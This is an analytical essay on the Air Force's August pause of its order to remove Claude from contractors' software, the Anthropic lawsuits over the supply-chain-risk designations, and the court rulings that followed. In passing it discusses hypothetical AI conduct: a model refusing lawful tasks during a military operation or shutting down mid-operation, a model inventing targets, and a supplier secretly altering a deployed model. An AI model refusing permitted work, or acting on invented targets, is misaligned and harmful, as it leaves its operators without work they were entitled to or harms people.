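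No similar message from the Army or the Navy has become public, though either service may have sent one privately, as the Air Force did. A company that worked for both the Air Force and the Navy had no published basis for assuming the pause applied beyond the Air Force. It might have had to keep removing Claude from its Navy work while leaving it in place in its Air Force work.

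## Four explanations for the reversal

The Air Force was ordering contractors to remove Claude on 9 July, but by mid-August it had told them to wait. The main possible explanations are Anthropic's lawsuits, the difficulty of doing without Claude, the NSA's interest in Mythos, and competition with China. No one involved in the decision has publicly given any of these as the reason, so the best available tests are whether an explanation fits the dates and whether it applies to the software contractors use rather than the military's own.

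### The lawsuits

Anthropic was fighting the two designations in two courts that summer. In April, Judge Lin in San Francisco had refused to pause the case there while the other one went ahead, as Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) noted. On 10 June Anthropic asked Lin for summary judgment, a final decision on the written record without a trial. On 24 June the government asked for a judgment in its own favor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. If Lin ruled for Anthropic, its temporary protection from the § 3252 designation would become permanent.

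The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the § 4713 designation, which mattered more to contractors because it was still in force. When the judges heard the case in May, Karen LeCraft Henderson said she saw no evidence for the Pentagon's finding and called it a "spectacular overreach". Neomi Rao asked on what basis the court could second-guess Hegseth. The judges did not indicate when they would rule, according to a report on AM 590 The Answer's website. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also waiting for that ruling.

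Lin's hearing on 30 July is the public event that best fits the dates. Within five minutes of the start, she said the record had in some ways "gotten worse for the government". She also saw no evidence that Anthropic could alter a model after delivery or "flip some kind of kill switch", according to Axios' *Judge says government's case got "worse" in Anthropic fight* (2026). A spectator's account, *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), reports that the government had ended its brief by arguing that "only modest relief is warranted" if it lost, and that Lin had asked Anthropic to propose what the final judgment should look like. She set no date for her decision, but by that evening the government's lawyers had good reason to expect a defeat.

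Preparations for the hearing may also have drawn attention to the Air Force's letters. One of the five questions Lin had sent the lawyers in advance was whether any agency had ended its contracts with Anthropic, or begun winding down its use of Claude, since her injunction. To answer, the government's lawyers had to find out what the Pentagon was doing, and they could easily have learned that the Air Force was threatening contractors with the loss of all their Pentagon business.

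That threat would have been awkward to defend. According to Parloff, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, told Lin that the case no longer involved a "secondary boycott", meaning punishment of other companies for dealing with Anthropic. The Air Force's letter was narrower than Hegseth's original ban because it concerned software for weapons and control systems, but the penalty it threatened covered a company's entire Pentagon business. Lin's injunction also barred guidance to contractors that put the § 3252 designation into effect, and Anthropic was asking her to order the government to report on its compliance. A cautious lawyer might have advised the Air Force to suspend the letters before she ruled. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but no public document shows that anyone gave such advice.

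A simpler argument for waiting was also that the government might lose in court. Breaking Defense pointed out in July that a judge could then require agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal. Suppose that removing Claude would cost the engineering firm in the earlier example $100,000, and that a delay of a few weeks would cost the Air Force the equivalent of $10,000. Waiting would save $100,000 if the government lost and waste $10,000 if it won. On these invented figures, waiting is better if the chance of the government losing is above about 9%.

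However, Anthropic needed to win in both courts to free contractors from the designations, and the July hearing improved its prospects only in the court where it was already ahead. Even two wins might not have ended the removal. Harlow told Lin that if she found fault with the § 3252 designation, the Pentagon would probably correct the problem and reach the same decision again. He also asked her to preserve the agencies' right to stop using Anthropic's products.

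No filing that challenges the July notices has come to light, and there are signs that Anthropic did not contest them. Its lawyer, Michael Mongan, told Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the company had only limited, second-hand information about how far agencies were winding down their use. Neither published account of the hearing reports that he or Lin mentioned the Air Force. In her ruling of 27 August, Lin wrote that the government had been complying with her injunction for more than five months. She is unlikely to have written that if Anthropic had shown her the July letter and called it a violation.

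Neither court ruled in Anthropic's cases in the weeks before the message. Lin's ruling came after it, and the D.C. case was still pending on 28 August, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on 25 September. The same court helped Anthropic's due process argument on 18 August, when it ruled in a separate case that the government should have given a company called Hesai notice before labeling it a "Chinese military company", but the Air Force had already sent the stand-by message.

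Both lawsuits had been running since March, so the Air Force knew about them when it sent the July letter. If they caused the reversal, it is unclear why they did not prevent the original order. The hearing may partly explain this. A pause also carried some risk in court, because letting contractors keep Claude could weaken the government's claim that it needed to act urgently against Anthropic.

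The best evidence for the litigation explanation is still the Air Force's warning that the outcome of the lawsuits could lead it to reverse its guidance. That guidance allowed contractors to keep Claude, so reversing it would have meant ordering removal again, presumably after the government won. Whoever wrote the message seems to have expected the courts to decide what happened next, which would have been a reason to wait. But lawyers often add such a warning to instructions that a court might overturn, and the Air Force said that litigation might end the pause, not that litigation had caused it.

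Congress added to the uncertainty. According to the spectator's account, while Lin was hearing the case, next year's defense bill contained language that would prohibit designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a law would make it harder for the Pentagon to repeat the designation if it lost in court. But a bill that might pass months later is a weak reason to suspend a September deadline.

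### Reliance on Claude and the trouble of removing it

The Times interpreted the changing instructions as a sign that Hegseth faced a dilemma over how to punish a company "deeply embedded in the defense-industrial complex" without harming the military's mission. It did not attribute this interpretation to any official. The strongest version of this explanation is that the Air Force had told contractors to remove a tool that some weapons or control software depended on, realized the mistake and told them to hold off.

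Officials told the same reporters that the military had nearly finished replacing Claude, which was probably close to the truth. In mid-September the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But the officials were talking about the military's own systems, not contractors' software, so they and the Times may both have been right.

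The replacement is still a problem for the Times's interpretation. If the military depended less on Claude in August than in March, its own needs are an odd reason to relax the ban in August. Contractors were probably becoming less dependent on it too, since many had begun looking for alternatives in the spring. For the interpretation to be right, the Air Force would have to have discovered a dependence it had not known about in July.

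It had a good opportunity to do so. AFRL had told its contractors to report their use of Anthropic's products by 1 August, and the Air Force most likely sent the stand-by message in the first half of that month. The reports could have shown that particular weapons programs needed Claude, or only that many companies could manage without it but could not finish removing it by 1 September.

The second explanation, that compliance was too difficult in the time allowed, is more plausible than a hidden dependence on Claude. No weapon that would stop working without Claude has come to light, and if there were one or two, the Air Force could have asked Davies for temporary exemptions instead of releasing every large contractor from the deadline. A general pause makes more sense if the problem was widespread, as difficulties with inventories, forms and contract changes would be.

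Contract changes alone could have taken longer than the schedule allowed. The real reports are not public, but suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 companies reported using Claude and a fifth of them needed contract changes. If the Air Force's contracting officers could settle five changes each working day, the 200 changes would take eight weeks, and AFRL had allowed four. A modest share of difficult cases would have been enough to cause a backlog.

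The July threat also made a missed deadline awkward for the Air Force. On 2 September it might have had to decide whether to stop buying from companies that build its aircraft because some of their software still contained Claude. That would have hurt the Air Force more than Anthropic, but contractors would have taken the next deadline less seriously if it hadn't followed through. The Air Force avoided this choice by telling everyone in August to stand by.

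Lockheed's expectation of "minimal impacts" is some evidence against both versions. If the largest contractors could comply easily, the Air Force had less reason to suspend the order for them. But Lockheed had little to gain from complaining in public, and other companies may have been less prepared.

A more serious objection is that difficulty would normally lead to an extension. The Air Force could have moved its deadline from 1 September to the Pentagon's deadline of 29 September without asking anyone. Instead it told contractors that removal was not required for now, and the public part of the message gives no new date. Perhaps the reports showed that even 29 September was unrealistic. The Air Force could not change the Pentagon's deadline, so an indefinite pause may have been the most it could offer. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not account for the warning about litigation.

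On the other hand, compliance trouble would explain why the Air Force acted alone. The lawsuits affected the Army and Navy just as much, so if Pentagon lawyers had wanted a pause, they would probably have told all the services. The Air Force had chosen an early deadline, so it might have run into trouble first. This is only modest evidence, because the other services may have sent similar messages that nobody has published.

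### Mythos

The Mythos explanation is that the government needed Anthropic to keep cooperating, so it eased the pressure on the company's customers. By August the NSA had been using Mythos for months. The Times reported that early that month officials called in executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers to tell them that the government would review new models for dangers, including the ability to break into classified systems. The review would be easier to run with a company willing to help.

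Such a concession would have mattered to Anthropic because contractors were important customers. The company told Lin that the full ban would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and would reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. An official who wanted to improve relations could have offered not to enforce the ban on those customers for a while.

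The dates count against this explanation. The NSA was using Mythos by 19 April, almost three months before AFRL's notice, and the Commerce Department had lifted its export controls by 1 July. The Air Force ordered the removal after both events. If the NSA's dependence on Anthropic did not stop the order in July, something else would have to explain why it mattered in August. The meeting with AI companies might, but it was about the safety of new models, and nothing connects it with the Air Force.

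The two sides also did not act as though they had reached an understanding. In May, a reporter asked Michael whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favor, and he replied, "not at the Department of War." At the July hearing, Mongan complained of a "campaign of retaliation" and pressed Lin for a quick final judgment.

Mythos may have mattered indirectly, through the lawsuit. Lin asked the government whether agencies doing national security work had expanded their use of Claude, including Mythos. Harlow objected that the answer was sensitive and involved events after the ban. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment*, Lin replied that she had been a prosecutor and that what people do after a crime can shed light on their motives. Harlow said he was not authorized to answer that day and asked for a week to prepare a response if she wanted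 one. A week from the hearing was 6 August, within the period when the Air Force probably changed its guidance.

Officials checking how the military used Anthropic's products might well have noticed that the Air Force was telling contractors to remove them. But suspending the order would not have made the government's position more consistent, because it would have given Lin another example of the Pentagon tolerating software it called dangerous. In her ruling, she used the government's continuing discussions about Mythos as evidence against the government, but she did not mention the stand-by message.

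A narrower version of the explanation is that the Air Force may have wanted contractors to keep using Mythos. AFRL's order covered every Anthropic product, so a contractor using Mythos to look for flaws in its radar software would have had to stop. The NSA was looking for similar flaws in military networks, so the Air Force might reasonably have valued this work. However, no contractor has publicly said that it used Mythos on Air Force work, and the Air Force could have exempted Mythos without pausing the removal of other Anthropic products.

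The fear of losing a powerful cyberweapon helps explain why the NSA kept its access, but it explains much less about why an ordinary programmer at a contractor could keep Claude.

### China

When more than 1,300 AI workers called for the country to slow AI development, some people inside the Trump administration answered, "What about China?" They believed the United States had a lead of roughly six months and feared losing it, according to the Times. American experts estimated that China was perhaps six months or less behind on the most advanced models and probably years behind in making advanced chips. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor and former National Security Council official, said Chinese officials "realize there is a gap in capability that may play to our strengths."

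With a lead that short, taking a leading American model away from military contractors could look self-defeating. A contractor that spends several months rebuilding its tools around another model may lose much of the advantage the American lead was supposed to give it, while Chinese firms keep using the best models they have. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, made a related complaint about the June export controls, which were the Trump administration's first on AI models and hit an American company while the administration was loosening controls on China.

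Such arguments had already changed policy that year. In May Trump scrapped a draft order that would have required AI companies to submit their models for a 90-day safety review. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others had persuaded him that the review would give Chinese competitors an advantage. Someone in the administration could plausibly have made the same argument about the Air Force's order.

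The argument from the six-month lead is weaker for contractors than it first appears. The lead is the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and banning Claude from military work does not make American models worse. Contractors could switch to OpenAI's or Google's models. They would lose time while switching, and perhaps some quality afterwards, but they would not be left with models only as good as China's. The harm to the military depends on how much better Claude is than its American rivals for the particular job, which an estimate of the lead over China does not measure.

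Concern about China can also be an argument for the ban. Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations did not mention China, but his objection could apply to a war with China. An American commander might find that a model refused a task or that its supplier's terms forbade it, while a Chinese commander would probably face no such limits from a domestic supplier. On this view, a slightly worse model that the military can use for any lawful purpose is safer than a better one with restrictions.

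People who want to keep Claude worry about losing capability every day, while supporters of the ban worry about losing control in a crisis. The loss of capability seems more important for a programmer using Claude to write and test ordinary software, who can switch tools if Claude refuses, but a refusal is the more serious risk for a system that chooses targets. The Air Force's July letter concerned software for weapons and control systems, which could include both kinds of work.

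The competition with China did not change in any known way between 9 July and the stand-by message. Trump was due to discuss AI with President Xi Jinping in late September, but no source links that meeting to Air Force contractors. The officials who worried about China were discussing regulation and export controls. The Pentagon insisted that the military still had immediate access to the world's most advanced AI despite the ban, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the ban was helping China.

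### Weighing the four

The Air Force most likely reversed course because of both the lawsuits and the difficulty of compliance. Contractors' reports were due around the time of the message, and the Air Force could have learned from them that its schedule would not work. With two courts still to rule, it then had little reason to spend weeks negotiating contract changes that a judge might make pointless. Together, the two factors would explain the timing of the message and the warning about litigation, which neither explains well alone. This is an inference, and the full message or a single internal email could disprove it.

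Mythos and China both gave the White House reasons to keep Anthropic healthy, which helps explain why senior officials might have tolerated a pause. They are weaker explanations of why the Air Force ordered one. Neither explains why the change came in August, and the Air Force could have protected the NSA's work without telling contractors anything. The Times's idea of a dilemma probably describes the ban as a whole correctly, but it explains this message well only if the difficulty of removing Claude from contractors' software had become clearer since July.

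| Explanation | Did it change between 9 July and mid-August? | Does it bear on contractors' software? | Does anyone with knowledge give it as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Partly: the 30 July hearing went badly for the government, but neither court ruled | Yes | No; the Air Force mentioned it only as something that might change the guidance |
| Reliance on Claude | No known increase; the military's own reliance was falling | Yes, to an unknown extent | No; it is the Times's interpretation |
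| Difficulty of compliance | Probably: AFRL's reporting deadline was 1 August | Yes, directly | No |
| Mythos | Little: the NSA's use began by April | Only indirectly | No |
| China | No known change | Only indirectly | No |

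## Court rulings and the completed phase-out after August

Judge Lin struck down the § 3252 designation on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation on 25 September, four days before the Pentagon's removal deadline. The Air Force had warned contractors that litigation might lead it to change its guidance again, so the government's actions around these rulings help show whether the August message was a pause or a change of policy.

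### Lin's final ruling

In March, Lin had found only that Anthropic would probably win. In her final ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated § 3252. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quoted her statement that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics.

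The government had by then produced the documents behind its decisions, and Lin called the record "slim". Michael's memo contained the whole rationale. Apart from a vendor's report of 26 February, every other document supporting the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or came from the lawsuit itself. Lin found no evidence in the vendor's report of the risks Michael described. The government cited a Supreme Court case to argue that an official may have a preferred outcome before the formal review begins. Lin replied that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering, whereas Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth's order.

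The government had also changed its reasons for the designation. In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version, and by the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin took this as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. Dropping an argument after learning that it is wrong is not dishonest in itself, but the change left the designation based on what had been a secondary worry. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" AI model, and its only remaining objection to Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company.

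Lin also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for the assessment. Lin answered that nobody had shown the Pentagon had amended the rule. Section 3252 also requires the notice to Congress to discuss the less intrusive measures considered, but the six identical letters Hegseth sent to committees did not. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Congress had made these steps the main check on a power that lets the government bypass the usual protections for contractors.

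On retaliation, Lin relied partly on a new concession by the government, which had written that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the ban by accepting the Pentagon's terms, which would seriously undermine the government's claim that the refusal caused the ban. Her inference is weaker than she suggests, because Hegseth had told Amodei that he would act if Anthropic refused, and a statement that lawyers wrote months later is poor evidence of what he would have done if Amodei had agreed. The government hurt its case more at the July hearing, when Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment and its lawyer was reluctant to say yes or no.

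### What Lin blocked and what she allowed

Lin set aside both Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation, and granted a permanent injunction, with its exact terms in a separate order. The government had asked her to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. She refused, noting that the Pentagon had identified no harm from more than five months without it. She also refused to delay the injunction by seven days.

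For contractors, the end of Hegseth's order mattered most. He had never withdrawn his ban on their commercial dealings with Anthropic, and at the March hearing the government's lawyers had declined to agree to an injunction against it. After 27 August, a contractor could cite a final judgment if a customer demanded that it stop using Claude for civilian work.

Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers, because the company had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She also ruled for several agencies, including the Commerce Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on a separate claim that they had acted without legal authority, because they had taken only interim steps against Anthropic.

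As in March, Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. It was less clear whether her ruling covered the removal memos. She held that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it relied on Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation to order staff to stop using Anthropic's products. She appears to have meant Davies's March memo, which she had described earlier in the ruling. She did not mention the April memo, which set the deadline the Air Force was working to. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the removal continued under § 4713 and its ordinary purchasing powers.

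Lin thought those ordinary powers might have been enough from the start. Procurement rules stop contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has debarred. But the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a standard Claude subscription might well count as one. To use this rule, the Pentagon would also have had to debar Anthropic, which requires notice and a hearing.

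Supporters of the ban thought Lin had missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He agreed with her that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. His objection is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin allowed, but a weaker defense of a ban that covered civilian agencies and contractors' private business.

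The ruling gave the Air Force no new reason to restart the removal and no obligation to cancel it. If the August message paused the removal until the courts had finished, the pause would have continued, because the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled.

### Why Michael could say the ban still applied

Michael was legally correct when he said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk. Lin's ruling did not affect the § 4713 designation, because only the D.C. Circuit can review it. That designation had been in force continuously since March.

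Michael said that the designation applied to the military's suppliers as well as to the Pentagon. That was true of the suppliers' work for the Pentagon, but § 4713 does not cover a contractor's civilian business, and Lin had just struck down the order that did. A contractor that read only Michael's post could easily have thought the ban was broader than it was.

The statement also makes it unlikely that the August message was part of a wider decision to drop the ban. Michael had just suffered a defeat that would have let the Pentagon back down without admitting a mistake, and he responded by insisting on the designation.

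### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Neomi Rao joined it and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude was a national security risk in Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the department.

The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in Section 4713. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Nobody had shown that Anthropic planned sabotage, so the Pentagon needed "manipulate" to cover less sinister conduct.

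Henderson's dissent, which Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) excerpts, sets out two readings of "manipulate." Anthropic argued that manipulating a product means deliberately subverting it by deception, while the Pentagon argued that it means operating or controlling it, whatever the motive, as a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. The majority accepted the Pentagon's reading. Henderson thought both were possible in English but that the surrounding words favored Anthropic's narrower one.

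For example, a supplier might hide code in its mapping software so that the maps fail during a war. Both readings would cover that supplier. Another might sell mapping software that will not plot routes for missiles, and state this in the manual. Only the majority's reading would cover the second supplier, because it has controlled what its product does without deceiving anyone.

Henderson has the stronger argument. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" describe hostile acts, and a general phrase at the end of a list normally refers to more of the same kind. The phrase "any person" helps the Pentagon less than it seems to, because it widens who may pose a risk but not what they must be likely to do. The majority's best textual support is probably "extract data", which a company can do without malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticized the majority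 for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

Under the majority's broad reading, the Pentagon could fairly easily show that the facts fit, because Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude. Anthropic trains the model on a written "constitution" of principles, and the judges quoted Amodei as saying this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The majority also cited the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation, which in the majority's view had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

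Katsas ended by warning that an AI model with too many limits might shut down and ruin a military operation, while a model with none might invent a target and kill the wrong people. He wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance these risks. This is a reasonable view of who should choose the military's weapons, and Anthropic did not dispute it. The harder question was whether Hegseth could also use this statute against a supplier that disagreed with his choice.

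### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. Under § 3252, an "adversary" must threaten to sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, and Lin read this as a law about covert attacks. She therefore looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its software, found almost none, and called the government's case slim. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, an open restriction was enough, so the majority did not need evidence of covert sabotage and found ample support for the government's case.

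The judges also reviewed different government actions. Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation together. A civilian agency's decision to stop using Claude is hard to explain as a precaution against failure in battle, so the wider ban made retaliation look more likely. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, the part of the ban with the clearest military purpose.

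On the First Amendment, however, the courts reached opposite conclusions from much the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a $200 million agreement. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when he refused the contract term. The majority called Hegseth's attacks on the company "pungent" but thought his post was mainly about the refusal, and it could "discern no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the ban.

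Lin could point out in reply that Anthropic had refused the same term privately for months, and that she had found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The company had therefore gone unpunished for both speaking publicly and refusing privately. The ban came when it did both at once and its refusal became final. This sequence alone doesn't show what Hegseth would have done about a final refusal that stayed private.

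The burden of proof matters a great deal in such a case. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. As the majority described its test, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The majority's timeline is good evidence that general advocacy did not provoke the Pentagon, but it is weaker evidence about the public criticism in February, which Michael had listed in his memo as a reason for distrust. Henderson did not address the question because she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone.

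The courts also differed on due process. The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object. Lin had found no urgency that justified acting before notifying Anthropic. She thought earlier notice would have made a real difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. She seems right that notice would have helped correct the Pentagon's mistake about access, but it would have done less to answer the D.C. Circuit's concern, since Anthropic agreed that it trained restrictions into the model.

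Anthropic told Defense News that it respectfully disagreed with the decision and was considering an appeal to the full court. The company said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business and had hurt its reputation before a planned public offering.

### The end of the military's own use

The Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems without waiting for the D.C. Circuit. In mid-September, Vincent had reported a plan to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October. The plan matched Davies's deadline of 29 September and what the government's lawyer had told Lin in July.

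In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven the week before. These accounts can both be true if the Pentagon finished removing the software around its deadline. But the BBC's account is hard to reconcile with that of officials who told the New York Times in mid-August that the Pentagon had already stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven altogether. Those officials may have been describing most of Maven, or a decision that engineers had not finished carrying out. Their figure of close to 100% of systems now looks a little optimistic, although even an accurate figure could leave out one important system.

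Taken literally, the Pentagon's claim to have stopped using all Anthropic products would cover the NSA's use of Mythos. But officials had previously treated that use as an experiment separate from the removal of Claude, and may have done so again. Lin wrote on 27 August that the government was "even now" discussing work with Anthropic on the model.

The completed removal is much more consistent with a pause than with a change of policy. If the Pentagon had decided that Claude was acceptable, it would have been unlikely to keep replacing it in its most important targeting system. It could still have become more lenient toward contractors, because removing Claude from military systems did not remove it from the tools that companies use to write software.

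### What the rulings meant for contractors

The D.C. Circuit's decision made it less likely that the § 4713 designation would end before contractors had to act on it. The designation had applied all along, so the decision created no new duty for them.

Blank Rome's attorneys suggested in Law360 that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, but neither ruling requires this. Lin's ruling gave the engineering firm in the earlier example stronger grounds to object to the radar contractor's form, which required removal across the whole company. The firm still had good reason to prepare for removal on its Air Force jobs. It might give up Claude everywhere anyway, because keeping two sets of tools apart costs money and a mistake on a signed form could cost more.

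The ruling also worried companies with no connection to Anthropic. CCIA, the technology trade association, argued that the decision broadened the activities that count as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. Many software licenses forbid some uses, and many products block some commands. Under the majority's reading, a supplier could risk exclusion by refusing to remove such a limit if the Pentagon disliked it. The secretary would still have to find in writing that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but the Anthropic case suggests that judges may not examine those findings closely.

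The ruling left contractors that had stood by since August four days to meet the Pentagon's 29 September deadline, and AFRL had said in July that it wanted 28 days for its own processing. If the Air Force was waiting for the courts, it could not realistically have held these companies to that deadline. They would have needed a later date or an exemption.

The judges upheld Hegseth's power to exclude Anthropic, but their decision did not by itself restart the removal. Contractors had received their instructions and dates from the Pentagon and the Air Force, so a company standing by would have needed a new instruction before a removal date applied to it again. The period after 25 September is therefore the best test of what the August message meant. A prompt new order would mean that the message had been a pause for litigation. If the Air Force instead left contractors alone for months after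 the Pentagon had won, it would in effect have changed its policy toward them, even if the ban remained on paper.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that the decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier rulings and Lin's judgment. The Pentagon declined to comment on the litigation.

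Anthropic presented the case as a threat to business in general, warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This was sensible advocacy, because a full court is more likely to rehear a case that affects many companies than one about a single company's lost contracts.

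Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief filed on 20 October. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan, although these three all served in Democratic administrations.

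The former officials argued that the designation was a pretext because Hegseth had announced the penalty on social media before anyone prepared a formal justification. They also argued, on a point that had received less attention in the rulings, that a proper review would have examined the two capabilities Anthropic refused to provide. The Pentagon had not explained why it should conduct mass surveillance of Americans or how it could do so lawfully, and it had not reconciled fully autonomous weapons with the country's commitments under international law. Losing one of these capabilities was not much of a security risk if the Pentagon had no use for it, as Michael had said of domestic surveillance.

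The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful uses, no matter which ones, and it feared disputes about where the limits lay. But the former officials' argument is still relevant to whether exclusion was necessary, because the danger of a restriction depends on how often it would matter.

The officials' claim about the decision's reach was better supported. The D.C. Circuit alone hears challenges under § 4713, so its reading of "manipulate" applies to every contractor in the country. The officials wrote that "no other court can revisit it", which is slightly too strong, since the Supreme Court could. But no other appeals court can disagree, and disagreement among appeals courts is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

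The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. These cases are some evidence that the full court is less deferential than some of its panels, but they are few and do not show how often it refused requests for rehearing. Federal appeals courts grant very few such requests, though Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make this one stronger than most.

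Lin's case could also continue. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of her March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it now had. Her final judgment had largely replaced that injunction, so an appeal of the judgment would matter more. A government victory in that appeal could revive the § 3252 designation, but it would add little to the Pentagon's power over contractors while § 4713 remained available.

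As December approached, the Pentagon could legally exclude Anthropic from its contractors' military work, though Anthropic might still persuade a court to take that authority away. Rehearing the case would not suspend the designation unless the court also ordered that, but it would give the Air Force the same reason to wait that it had in August, when removing Claude from contractors' software might have meant paying for work that a court would later make unnecessary.
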